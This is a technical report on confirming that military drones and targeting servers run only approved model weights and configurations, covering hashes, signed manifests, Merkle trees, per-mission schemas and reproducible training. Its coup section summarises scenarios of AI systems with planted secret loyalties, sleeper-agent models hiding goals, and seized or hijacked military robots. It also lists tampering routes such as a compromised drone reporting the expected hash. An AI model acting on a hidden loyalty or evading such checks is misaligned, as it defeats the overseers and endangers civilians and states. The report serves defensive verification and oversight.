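# Verifying that fielded military systems run only approved model weights and configurations

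## What must be proved, and to whom

Armed forces now field weapons and command systems that depend on machine learning, in which engineers train software on examples instead of writing out its rules. Before such a system enters service, an authority reviews one version and accepts it for military use. Verifying fielded systems means repeatedly confirming that the drones, vehicles, aircraft and servers in use still run the accepted version. Visual inspection is little help, because replacing a drone's software doesn't change its appearance or weight, and may not change how it flies until it meets a situation that the two versions handle differently.

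The verification problem applies to servers as much as to drones. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude ran inside Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software able to select targets and direct force is itself a weapon, whatever munition carries out the strike.

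### Four terms and an invented fleet

Weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. For example, a toy detector rates how hot an object is and how closely its outline resembles a tank, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It multiplies heat by a weight of 0.7 and outline by a weight of 0.3, then adds the results. A lorry with heat 0.9 and outline 0.6 scores 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81. A real model has millions or billions of weights, and nobody can reliably tell what it will do by reading them.

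Configuration is everything other than weights that shapes behaviour and can be set separately, such as thresholds, prompts (standing instructions to a language model), target libraries and geographic limits. If the toy detector reports a tank only when the score exceeds 0.9, it does not report the lorry as one. If the threshold is lowered to 0.8, the detector reports the lorry as a tank even though its weights have not changed.

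A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if any bit of the file changes. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba. Capitalizing the first letter alters a single bit, and the hash then begins 185f8db3. The full hash is 64 characters long whether the file holds one word or a whole model, and no known method can feasibly compute a second file that matches a given hash.

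A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a file and that anyone with the matching public key can check. If an approving official signs a configuration file, a mechanic at a remote airfield who has only the public key can confirm that her copy matches the one the official signed. If even one character has changed, the check fails. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed the file, but not that the file is any good or that the signer was authorized to have the key.

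A recurring example will be an imaginary air force that operates 1,000 armed drones. Each drone carries 4 GB of weights (about two billion numbers at two bytes each) and a small configuration file. The file sets the confidence threshold, the permitted target types, the boundary of the permitted area, and whether a human operator must consent to each strike. The approved version requires the operator's consent. The authority accepted one set of weights and one configuration file, so all 1,000 drones should carry identical copies.

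The consent setting has real counterparts. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission cycle alone but reportedly leave the final decision to strike to an operator. Both design and operating procedure keep the drone in that more limited role. An inspector can look for a limit set in software, but examining the drone's files won't show whether a crew respects a limit that exists only in standing orders.

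### The lawful approver

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). (The department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.) The current version whose full text is public, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from a human operator. Unless an exemption applies, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve such a weapon before formal development. Before fielding, it needs a second approval from the same officials, except that the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

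At the development stage, these officials examine a design and a set of plans. They verify, among other things, that the design lets commanders exercise appropriate human judgment over force, that the weapon will keep its engagements within the intended time and area or else stop or ask for human input, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding, they verify that protections against tampering and cyber attack are in place, that testers have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including interference by unauthorised parties, and that the legal review is complete. Testers must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, although this capability also makes the weapon a more attractive target for intruders.

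Many armed systems never reach these officials. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode, supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones against attacking materiel, and non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against materiel. Ordinary acquisition rules cover those. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and Congress has legislated on the notification of such waivers (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The review may have been rare. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying in March 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The invented fleet's two modes, with and without operator consent, differ by one line in its configuration file.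 If its owners intended to use both, the fleet would need senior approval under these rules.

Senior review is also only part of the approval. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, distinguish it from the law-of-war review, which decides whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon, and from test and evaluation, which establishes what the weapon can do. All three draw on the same evidence. But a supplier can sometimes finish its next iteration before the testers finish with the last one, so lawyers, testers and senior officials could each end up examining a slightly different build. The directive's list of checks before fielding doesn't require anyone to record exactly which files the officials accepted. The directive describes the approved system much more coarsely than a hash would, by its algorithms, missions, environments and target sets, and requires a fresh review when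 those differ substantially.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year. Wood and Hamilton, writing on 23 September, still described the two-stage review as current. A Senate committee's draft of the next defence act would write the existing review into statute, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Kane and Chaudhry describe a Pentagon board, created in January 2026, that can waive non-statutory requirements for testing, contracting and hiring. The board cannot waive a requirement that Congress has enacted.

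Britain reviews new weapons under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each party to determine, when it develops or acquires a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a party. Military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre carry out the British reviews. Article 36 covers all new weapons, autonomous or otherwise, but addresses only their lawfulness. It does not specify which official must decide, require a second approval before fielding, or tie the lawyers' conclusion to a particular set of files.

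### Six links in one claim

An officer who asserts that drone 417 runs the approved version is making six claims at once.

| Link | What has to be true | How it could fail in the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The files on record are the ones the reviewers accepted | The testers flew build 12 and a clerk recorded build 13 |
| Origin | The weights came from the stated training data and code | An engineer slipped doctored images into the training set |
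| Release | The people entitled to release this version did so | A thief with the signing key issued a lookalike |
| Loading | The drone received those files complete and unaltered | A depot laptop installed last year's configuration |
| Running | The processor is still executing what the crew loaded | Malicious code lowered the threshold in memory after take-off |
| Report | The answer that reaches the inspector is true | A compromised drone returned the expected hash while running something else |

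Loading is the easiest of these to check. A technician copies the files off the drone, hashes them on a computer she trusts, and compares the results with the record. The drone's report is harder to check because it comes from the machine that may be compromised. Anyone who has had a copy of the approved files can compute their hash, so rogue software can store that hash and return it when queried. A check that relies on the drone's ordinary software therefore proves very little against a capable attacker.

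The difficulty also depends on who needs convincing. A crew chief can examine the drone on a bench. An under secretary in the capital has to rely on reports from others, and a legislature, a court or an allied government usually sees only a summary of those reports. The information can become inaccurate at each step. Hashes help outsiders check the weights without possessing the 4 GB file. A parliamentary committee, for example, can hold a hash of the fleet's weights and compare it with one that its own inspector takes at an airfield.

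### Identity and behaviour

All six links concern identity, meaning whether the drone runs the approved version. Whether that version is safe, lawful and loyal is a separate question about behaviour. Identity has a yes-or-no answer, which a comparison of hashes can give when the links hold. No such comparison exists for behaviour, so testers try a sample of situations and infer the rest. A drone's cameras will capture more scenes than anyone could stage.

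An identity check does not establish whether a drone behaves correctly. If a technician corrects a spelling mistake in a comment in a drone's configuration file, the drone fails the check even though it behaves exactly as before. If the approved weights mistake a particular kind of ambulance for a missile launcher, all thousand drones pass the check and make that mistake.

Identity still matters because test results apply to the copies in service only if those copies match the one that testers examined. Wood and Hamilton point out that even small changes to a dataset or training process can shift a model's behaviour significantly and in ways that are hard to interpret. The approved version's test results therefore cannot be assumed to hold for a version that is nearly identical. Even for an exact match, the results apply only to the extent that conditions resemble those of the tests, which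 is why the directive also requires monitoring of changes in the operating environment, the data inputs and the way crews use the weapon.

### Who might break a link

An enemy is the most obvious party that might make unapproved changes. The directive's definition of failure includes enemy cyber attacks and infiltration of the industrial supply chain, so US policy already expects attempts on the drone and on the factories and software companies behind it. A supplier trained the model, knows it better than the customer does, and may keep some means of changing it after delivery. An insider, such as a depot technician, a release engineer or a records clerk, already has legitimate access to one of the links, and the motive may be innocent, as when a crew lowers a threshold because its drone keeps missing real targets.

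NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary can disable, degrade or "materially modify without Federal Government knowledge and approval" an AI system on which US forces depend. It also orders standard methods for testing high-security AI systems, including methods for "conformity verification", which it does not define but which is close to the subject of this report. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. The wording of the prohibition also leaves a gap for unlawful changes ordered from inside the government. The people who order such a change are neither a company nor, in the usual sense, an adversary, and they could claim that the government knew and approved.

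The remaining case is a commander or head of government who acts outside the law. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue for taking this case seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Even dictators depend on other people. Soldiers and officials can refuse an order, so a plotter has to win enough of them over. Machines that replace soldiers remove that obstacle, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways a small group could exploit the change.

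One route is open loyalty. In the paper's scenario, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the system to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which takes priority, so in some circumstances it carries out illegal orders. Another route is secret loyalty. In this scenario, the head of an AI company has its AI workforce build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to later systems, and eventually military robots that passed every security test turn on the state. The paper cites demonstrations of "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. The remaining route is exclusive access to superior AI, which a few people could use to hack into robots the military has already deployed.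 They might not need many robots, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

The argument assumes AI that surpasses top human experts, well beyond the systems of early 2025, and the loyalty routes also assume that armies and governments replace people with such AI. Forethought expects armies to be wary of handing over so much force without careful testing, but argues that military competition could rush deployment and that overseers may be unable to find a hidden loyalty planted by a developer far ahead of them technically. The concern about rushed deployment has some present-day support. Kane and Chaudhry report that Pentagon strategy now requires adoption of frontier models within 30 days of release, though that rule covers frontier models in general, not weapons specifically.

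Version checks help most against hijacking, but only when the hijackers change the software. If they replace the weights on 300 of the 1,000 drones, a reliable check finds 300 mismatches. If they leave the software alone and send forged orders that the approved version accepts, it finds none. If a secret loyalty was planted before approval, every drone passes the check because every drone runs the same flawed version. The check does stop a developer from showing auditors a clean model and shipping another. Forethought recommends that auditors search models, training data and training code for secret loyalties, and such an audit protects the fleet only if the fleet runs what the auditors examined.

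The checks can do harm when the approver is himself the danger. If he approves a bad version and his staff sign it, the drones will accept it as genuine, and they will reject the earlier, law-abiding version if a captain tries to restore it. Strict version control does force the plotter to go through a formal approval, which leaves a record and, under the US rule, needs three senior officials. A president can replace those officials or order the directive rewritten, but a review required by statute would be harder to remove. Forethought therefore also proposes buying military AI from several suppliers and barring any one person from directing enough military AI systems to stage a coup.

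*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon intends to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo gives the command the mission of building and sustaining unmanned forces. That is much narrower than authority over every armed drone, but fewer people could still end up handling more of the versions and updates. If the people suspected of causing a mismatch also receive the results of the checks, they can suppress it. Somebody outside their chain of command, such as an inspector general or a legislative committee, would need an independent copy of the approved hashes and a way to examine drones without their permission.

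## Recording exactly what was approved

An approval covers particular files, so someone must record which ones, usually in a manifest, which is a signed list of every file in the approved version with its hash. In its list of security controls for model weights, the American research organisation RAND recommends that operators check weights against hashes and signatures and keep one central inventory of the models in service.

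For the invented fleet, a technician freezes the release, then lists every file in the drone's storage with its path, size and SHA-256 hash. An approving official signs the list. The technician should copy the files from the drones flown in testing, because files on the supplier's build server may belong to a later build. If she hashes the files on those drones again after the last test flight, she can tell whether anyone changed one during the trials.

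The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a manifest format for machine-learning models. Each manifest lists the model's files and their hashes, can include annotations, and has one signature covering all of it. According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025), a manifest can also include details such as the model version, the training data and the hardware used. A weapons authority could add hashes of the legal review and test report to tie those documents to the model files.

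Some of those additions would be weaker evidence than others. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) separates integrity claims (this model has this hash) from provenance claims (this process produced it) and property claims (it achieved this score on this test). Anyone with the files can recompute a hash, but a reader of the manifest has to trust whoever signed it about the training process or the test score.

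### What SHA-256 guarantees

A SHA-256 hash is 256 bits long. It is difficult to construct a file that matches a given hash. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) also describes collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two files that share a hash.

Collision resistance matters most when the supplier is dishonest. An attacker who wants to replace approved weights must find a new file that matches the recorded hash, which would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. A supplier who plans the swap before the review can instead prepare many harmless and many harmful versions and look for any harmless and harmful pair with the same hash, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts. Even that would take about 11 million years on a machine computing a trillion trillion hashes a second. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 are unsuitable for a manifest because researchers have produced colliding files for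 both.

### One value for many files

A drone may hold thousands of files, and a legislative committee would rather keep one hash than thousands. Hashing all the files joined end to end would lose the boundaries between them, so files containing "ab" and "c" would produce the same hash as files containing "a" and "bc". Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, proposes integrity checks for a widely used model-serving platform and computes the single hash from the file-by-file manifest instead.

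A Merkle tree, or tree of hashes, also produces one value and lets an inspector check one part alone. A computer hashes each file, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, remains.

A toy rule for combining two numbers can be worked by hand. It multiplies the left number by 3 and the right one by 7, adds the products, and keeps the last two digits. Suppose a release has four files, with toy hashes of 41 for the weights, 16 for the inference software, 73 for the configuration and 08 for the target library.

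| Pair | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and inference software | 3 × 41 + 7 × 16 = 235 | 35 |
| Configuration and target library | 3 × 73 + 7 × 8 = 275 | 75 |
| Root | 3 × 35 + 7 × 75 = 630 | 30 |

If someone edits the configuration so that its hash becomes 74, the lower pair's hash becomes 78 and the root becomes 51. An inspector who holds only the original root, 30, notices the change without knowing which file to suspect.

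She can also check the configuration file by itself, without handling the weights. She hashes her copy and gets 73. The depot supplies two more numbers, 08 for the target library and 35 for the other pair. She combines 73 with 08 to get 75, then 35 with 75 to get 30, which matches her root. The depot could cheat under the toy rule because it has only a hundred possible results, but with SHA-256 it could not feasibly find false numbers that lead to the right root.

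The saving grows with the size of the tree. If engineers cut the 4 GB weights file into 4,000 blocks of 1 MB, an inspector can check any block with about twelve hashes, or 384 bytes. This makes spot checks possible, but they are weak against an attacker who alters very few blocks. A random sample of 300 blocks has about a 96% chance of including an altered block if the attacker changed 40, but only a 7.5% chance if he changed one.

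A tree can also follow the structure of the model. Gan and Ghodsi's method can compute a separate hash for each layer, one of the successive stages in which a model processes its input, so an auditor can confirm that an update changed only the intended layers. For a model with 932 layers, this increases the signed record from 558 bytes to 294 KB, which is still tiny compared with the model. Everyone must use the same block size and file order, because changing either gives a different root even when the files are identical.

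### How long hashing takes

At 500 MB per second, hashing takes 8 seconds for the drone's 4 GB of weights and about 33 minutes for a 1 TB server model. Published measurements are close to that speed. *PAL*M* (2026), which describes a system for recording how people train and use large models, reports about 27 seconds of hashing for a 15 GB model and 16 seconds for an 8 GB one. Dhekne (2026), in *Modelstamp*, measured about 310 MiB per second. At that speed, the drone would need 12 seconds and the server 51 minutes. A drone's onboard computer may be slower than the machines in these tests.

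The choice of hash function has some effect on speed. In tests on software for mobile networks, *rApp/xApp Attestation* (2026) found SHA-512 roughly twice as slow as SHA-256, and SHA3-256 slower still. Using a graphics processor makes a larger difference because it can hash many blocks of a Merkle tree at once. Gan and Ghodsi report that hashing an 8.6 GB model takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor, depending on the function. With SHA-256, a data-centre graphics processor was up to 52 times faster. Their headline figure of 269 times is for SHA3, which runs slowly on ordinary processors, whereas many of them have built-in instructions for SHA-256.

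Disk speed often limits how quickly a model file can be hashed. Kliukovkin timed the delivery of a 140 GB model to a server. Hashing the data as it arrived added less than 0.1% to the 37-minute download, because the processor could hash faster than the data came in. Hashing it in a separate pass afterwards added 53%, or about 20 minutes, because the machine had to read the whole file back from disk. A faster hash function would have saved little of that time. A depot should therefore hash files as it loads them. But that hash covers only what arrived, so an inspector who returns a month later must read the whole file again.

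Someone could also swap a file after a program hashes it but before the program uses it. The system in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) avoids this by loading the bytes it has just verified instead of opening the file again. Its median loading time was 6.17 seconds, compared with 5.62 seconds for ordinary loading, but the measurements varied so much that the true difference could be zero.

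The time a full check takes is therefore no reason to skip it before each drone flight, though it may be for very large server models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that checking a model near 1 TB takes tens of minutes on an ordinary processor, and notes that operators who find this too slow will store old results and rely on them. A stored result is worthless if someone has changed the model since. The paper proposes hashing on graphics processors and, after an update, rehashing only the changed parts of the tree.

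### What the manifest has to cover

Weights are the largest files on the drone, but changing any of several smaller items can alter what it does. Dhekne starts from the point that a model file can remain bit-for-bit identical while the software around it changes. The examples below use the invented drone or, for items that apply to language models, an invented planning server.

| Item | What it does | How changing it alone can alter behaviour |
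|---|---|---|
| Inference software | Runs the model on incoming data | A new release shrinks camera images by a different method, and small vehicles blur into the background |
| Compiler | Translates the software into processor instructions | It reorders additions, rounding shifts a score from 0.9001 to 0.8999, and a target drops below the threshold |
| Numerical precision | Sets how finely the computer stores each number | The software rounds the toy detector's weights from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.75 and 0.25, so the lorry scores 0.825 instead of 0.81 and passes a threshold of 0.82 |
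| Tokenizer | Splits text into numbered pieces for a language model | Two entries trade numbers, and the model processes "north" as "south" |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of extra weights to a model | An adapter trained on mislabelled images leads the model to classify fishing boats as patrol boats |
| System prompt | Gives a language model standing instructions | Someone deletes the line about flagging hospitals near a proposed target |
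| Thresholds | Set how confident the model must be | A cut from 0.9 to 0.8 makes the lorry count as a tank |
| Target library | Describes the objects the drone may attack | A new entry for a civilian lorry makes it a permitted target |
| Geographic limits | Mark where the drone may operate | One wrong digit moves the boundary across a town |
| Sensor calibration | Corrects for small differences between individual sensors | A one-degree error in camera angle moves the aim point 35 metres at a range of 2 km |

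The compiler example shows one reason identical weights can give different outputs. Precision is easy to overlook because software can round the weights as it loads them without changing the file on disk. The graphics processor's drivers and firmware also belong in the record.

Modelstamp's manifest records the model's hash and the installed versions of a fixed set of software packages. Before loading the model, Modelstamp checks the packages that matter to that model against the manifest. In 14 controlled scenarios, it flagged relevant changes and ignored unrelated ones. Dhekne concedes that the choice of relevant packages is an approximation. A version number is also weaker evidence than a hash, because someone can modify a package without changing its version number. Selective comparison makes sense on a research computer, where people often install unrelated packages, but a drone has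 a fixed set of software, so its manifest can hash everything.

The drone should also reject any file that the manifest doesn't list. A program that only checks the hashes of listed files will miss an added adapter that the inference software loads automatically. *rApp/xApp Attestation* demonstrates this general limit with a prototype that detected changes to the program code it hashed but missed changes anywhere else.

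Published systems differ in whether they hash the parts together. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) computes one hash over the base model and its adapter, and ties the system prompt to each output. The single hash prevents anyone from pairing an approved base with the wrong adapter, but a mismatch doesn't reveal which part changed. *PAL*M* hashes the model, tokenizer and adapter separately, which identifies the changed part but leaves the verifier to check that the combination is approved. A Merkle tree over the whole release identifies the changed part and also ties the parts together, provided that the authority approves the root and not a collection of separately acceptable parts.

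### The A400M crash in Seville

On 9 May 2015 an Airbus A400M, a four-engine military transport, crashed outside Seville on a pre-delivery test flight, killing four of the six crew. A separate computer runs each engine and uses a file of "torque calibration parameters" to interpret sensor readings of the engine's turning force, according to the BBC's *Fatal A400M crash linked to data-wipe mistake*. The Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data* reports that the data are unique to each engine and that the computer cannot run the engine without them.

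*Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017) describes extracts from a confidential report that Spanish military investigators completed in 2017. A failed attempt to install the engine software wiped the calibration data for three engines, and the next upload did not restore it. The aircraft took off with the software installed but without that data.

Engineering News' *A400M crash* reports that, according to the investigators' preliminary analysis, power froze on engines 1, 2 and 3 after lift-off, and only engine 4 still responded normally to the crew. Hepher's sources say that the three engines froze at maximum power while controllers were ordering the crew to stay at 1,500 feet, and that the engines locked at idle after the crew reduced thrust to comply.

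In October 2014, the engine makers had warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency that installation errors could erase engine data and that technicians might receive no alert before take-off. They were concerned about human error, whereas the fault in Seville was technical. The investigators still found the response insufficient and said the warning should have prompted a fuller analysis of the installation process. Airbus and the engine consortium also disagreed about whose staff should have installed the software. Airbus attributed the crash to several factors.

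If the second upload installed the engine software correctly, a hash check limited to that software would have passed on all four engines. A useful manifest would have listed the calibration file as required, so that the check failed if the file was missing. It could not have used a single calibration hash for all aircraft, or even for all the engines on one aircraft.

The hypothetical drones have the same problem, because each camera needs its own corrections. Their manifest needs one part that is identical across the fleet and a short individual part that ties each drone's calibration file to its camera's serial number. The workshop that calibrates the camera signs the individual part. The check must run after the last installation step, and the crew must get the result before take-off.

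In the strict mode of Kliukovkin's design for servers, any failure of the check, including a missing signature file, prevents the model from starting. Otherwise, an attacker could avoid the check by deleting the signature. Kliukovkin accepts that this lets an attacker who controls the storage keep the service offline. That tradeoff is usually acceptable for a drone on the ground, but shutting down in the air after a failed check could cause a crash, so the strict check should run before launch.

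### Settings that change with every mission

Some configuration has to change between missions. A drone that patrols a coast on Monday and a mountain pass on Tuesday needs a different boundary for each, and perhaps a different list of targets. If the approved version includes one fixed configuration file, changing these settings for a new mission makes the drone unapproved.

The strictest solution is to approve and hash every mission file. An inspector can then match the file on the drone to one that a named official accepted. But if each of the 1,000 drones flies one mission a day with its own file, and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each file, the reviews require about 21 people working eight hours every day. Under wartime pressure, reviewers would probably spend less and less time on each file, until the review became a formality.

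The alternative is to approve a schema, a file that lists each setting and its permitted values. The authority reviews the schema once, and its hash goes into the manifest along with the software that enforces it. Planners can then write new mission files without another review, and the drone rejects any file with a value the schema doesn't permit.

| Setting | Permitted by the invented schema | Tuesday's mission file | Result |
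|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 0.85 to 0.99 | 0.80 | Outside |
| Target types | Any of six listed vehicles | Two of the six | Inside |
| Area | Any shape within the approved region | A mountain pass within it | Inside |
| Operator consent | Required | Required | Inside |

The drone rejects the whole file if any value is outside its permitted range. The consent setting has only one permitted value, so no mission planner can switch it off.

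A schema makes more work for the testers, who must show that the drone behaves acceptably throughout the approved ranges. Even in this small example, 15 thresholds and 63 possible selections of targets make 945 combinations, not counting the possible boundaries. Two settings can be safe separately but dangerous together, such as a low threshold and a crowded town. The schema can include rules for such pairs, such as a minimum threshold of 0.95 in built-up areas, but only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

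Ranges also work poorly for some kinds of data, such as target libraries and the mission data files that help an F-35 identify threats. A computer can check that a threshold lies between 0.85 and 0.99, but it can't use a simple range to check whether a library entry describes a missile launcher or a bus. These files change less often than boundaries do, so reviewing and hashing each one is more practical.

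For the fleet, it seems best to approve each target library individually and use a schema to limit thresholds, areas and selections from the approved library. Planners should still sign each mission file, because otherwise anyone able to load a file could choose the most permissive settings the schema allows. The drone should also log the file's hash. Without that log, an investigator could establish after a bad strike only that the settings were within the schema's limits.

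### How the car industry identifies approved software

Carmakers face a similar problem because they change a car's software after regulators have approved that type of car. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from UNECE, the UN body that sets vehicle rules for many countries, has covered such updates since January 2021. It gives the software behind each regulated system an identifier called an RXSWIN, where X is the number of the regulation governing that system. Steering falls under Regulation 79, so in an example from UL, a safety-testing company, the identifier for steering software starts with "RX79", followed by the manufacturer's own number for that version.

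Separate identifiers keep a small change from reopening every approval. A carmaker can update the entertainment screen without changing the steering system's identifier. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that the manufacturer must record each update's purpose, the systems it may affect, whether it affects any approved requirement, the conditions for installing it, and confirmation that engineers have tested it. UL adds that the manufacturer must be able to restore the previous state if an update fails or stops partway. That requirement addresses the kind of failure that preceded the A400M crash.

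An RXSWIN is a label, and modified software could display the right one. An inspector who doubts the label can check the software itself against its "integrity validation data", the regulation's term for checksums or hashes that reveal changes.

An armed drone could have separate identifiers for targeting, navigation and communications, so that engineers could repair a radio without a new review of the targeting system. The boundaries would be harder to draw than in a car. If targeting and navigation use the same inference software, an update to it affects both, so both identifiers should change. Regulators are still extending the civilian scheme. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a May 2026 proposal to amend 13 UN regulations, including those on braking and steering, by adding provisions on software identification and updates.

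The car scheme relies heavily on the manufacturer, which assigns the identifiers and records whether an update affects an approved system. A military authority that copied this arrangement would let its supplier decide which changes to report. The authority would do better to keep the register itself and require the supplier to submit the hashes of every release, including those the supplier considers minor.

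## Tracing approved weights back to their training

A matching hash shows that a drone carries the weights on record, but not how the supplier produced them. A supplier could train on images it never declared, or add a final round of training that plants a hidden loyalty, and every copy of the resulting file would still match the manifest. To establish lineage, an auditor must show that the declared data and code produce exactly these weights.

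Training starts from random weights or an existing model. At each step, the computer processes a small batch of examples, measures the model's errors and adjusts the weights slightly. A long run can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and engineers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. An auditor can check such a run in four ways.

| Method | What the auditor does | Cost | What the auditor has to assume |
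|---|---|---|---|
| Full rerun | Repeats the training and compares hashes | At least as much computing as the original run | Honest reruns give identical weights |
| Sampled rerun | Repeats randomly chosen segments between checkpoints | Part of the original computing, plus storage for the checkpoints | Honest reruns give identical weights, and the sample includes a false segment if there are any |
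| Attested training | Checks a record that the processor signed during training | Under 6% extra training time in published tests | The processor works as designed and nobody has extracted its secret key |
| Cryptographic proof | Checks a short mathematical proof | Roughly 10,000 times the original computing or more, paid by the supplier | The proof covers the right data and code |

### Why honest reruns differ

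Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230. Adding the other 4 and rounding gives 1,230 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,230 to get 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

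Real processors keep more digits, but a training run involves an enormous number of additions, and each step builds on the last. A graphics processor (GPU) divides a long sum among its many cores and then combines the partial sums. Different types of GPU have different numbers and sizes of cores, so the software divides the same sum differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) trained the same models on three types of Nvidia GPU with the same software version, the same random seed and the software's deterministic settings. Runs on the same type of GPU matched, but runs on different types ended with different weights.

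Batch size also changes the order of addition. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines models in use, which can answer the same question differently even with all deliberate randomness switched off. Repeating one multiplication 1,000 times on one GPU gave identical results. But the software may split each sum among several cores to keep them busy when a batch is small, while one core can do a whole sum when the batch is large. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports a similar effect from splitting a model across a different number of GPUs.

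Training results can vary even on a single machine. Some fast software lets each core add its share to a total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. Language models in use can avoid this with almost no loss of speed, but one widely used part of their training can't.

These differences can affect behaviour. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites measurements on a 7-billion-weight model in which changes in batch size, GPU count and GPU generation shifted accuracy by up to nine percentage points. Even a harmless difference is a problem for an auditor, who cannot tell from a mismatched hash whether rounding or tampering caused it.

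### Repeating the whole run

For a full rerun, the supplier hands over the training data in the order it used them, the code, the settings, the starting weights and the random seeds. The auditor runs the training on her own machines and hashes the resulting weights. If the hash matches the manifest, the declared inputs produced the approved weights, and she doesn't need to trust the supplier's account of the training.

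Srivastava's team got matching results by calculating with more digits than the final weights need and rounding after each layer of the model. Rounding removes most small discrepancies, but not when two GPUs' values fall on either side of a rounding boundary. If one GPU computes 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies the choice. An auditor needed at most about 25 corrections per training step, but the trainer couldn't predict which ones would be needed, so its compressed log for the language model GPT-2 still took about 20 MB per step. A dishonest trainer could choose rounding directions to suit itself, but Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives it very little room to manipulate the result, because it still has to use the agreed data and settings.

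*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for a log by fixing the order of the additions. In a matrix multiplication, the most common operation in these models, each number in the result is a separate sum. The software computes many of these sums at once on the GPU but does the additions within each sum in a set order. It handled only one GPU per run and only 32-bit numbers, whereas large training runs use many GPUs and often numbers with fewer bits.

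Thinking Machines Lab also fixed the order of addition, so that batch size no longer affected the results. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the computing overhead and extended the method to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own outputs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a training run designed for outside audit, which fixed the order of addition within and between machines and regularly hashed the training state.

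| Source | What came out identical | Hardware | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and colleagues | Training of ResNet-50 (23 million weights) and fine-tuning of GPT-2 (117 million) | Three types of Nvidia GPU | 20–40% more time for the trainer, 30–70% for the auditor |
| Arun and colleagues | Training of a Llama model with 1 billion weights | Nvidia A100 and T4 | 67% on the A100, 374% on the T4 |
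| Thinking Machines Lab | 1,000 repeated runs of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, in use and not in training | GPU server | About 61.5% in a separate speed test on the smaller Qwen3-8B, later about 34% in SGLang |
| *OPEN-1B* | Training of the Open-1B model | Cluster of six machines | About five times the cost of ordinary software |

Open-1B's fivefold slowdown somewhat understates the overhead of reproducible training, because a slow network also held back the ordinary software used for comparison. On one machine, the reproducible version ran at about a tenth of the speed of optimised software.

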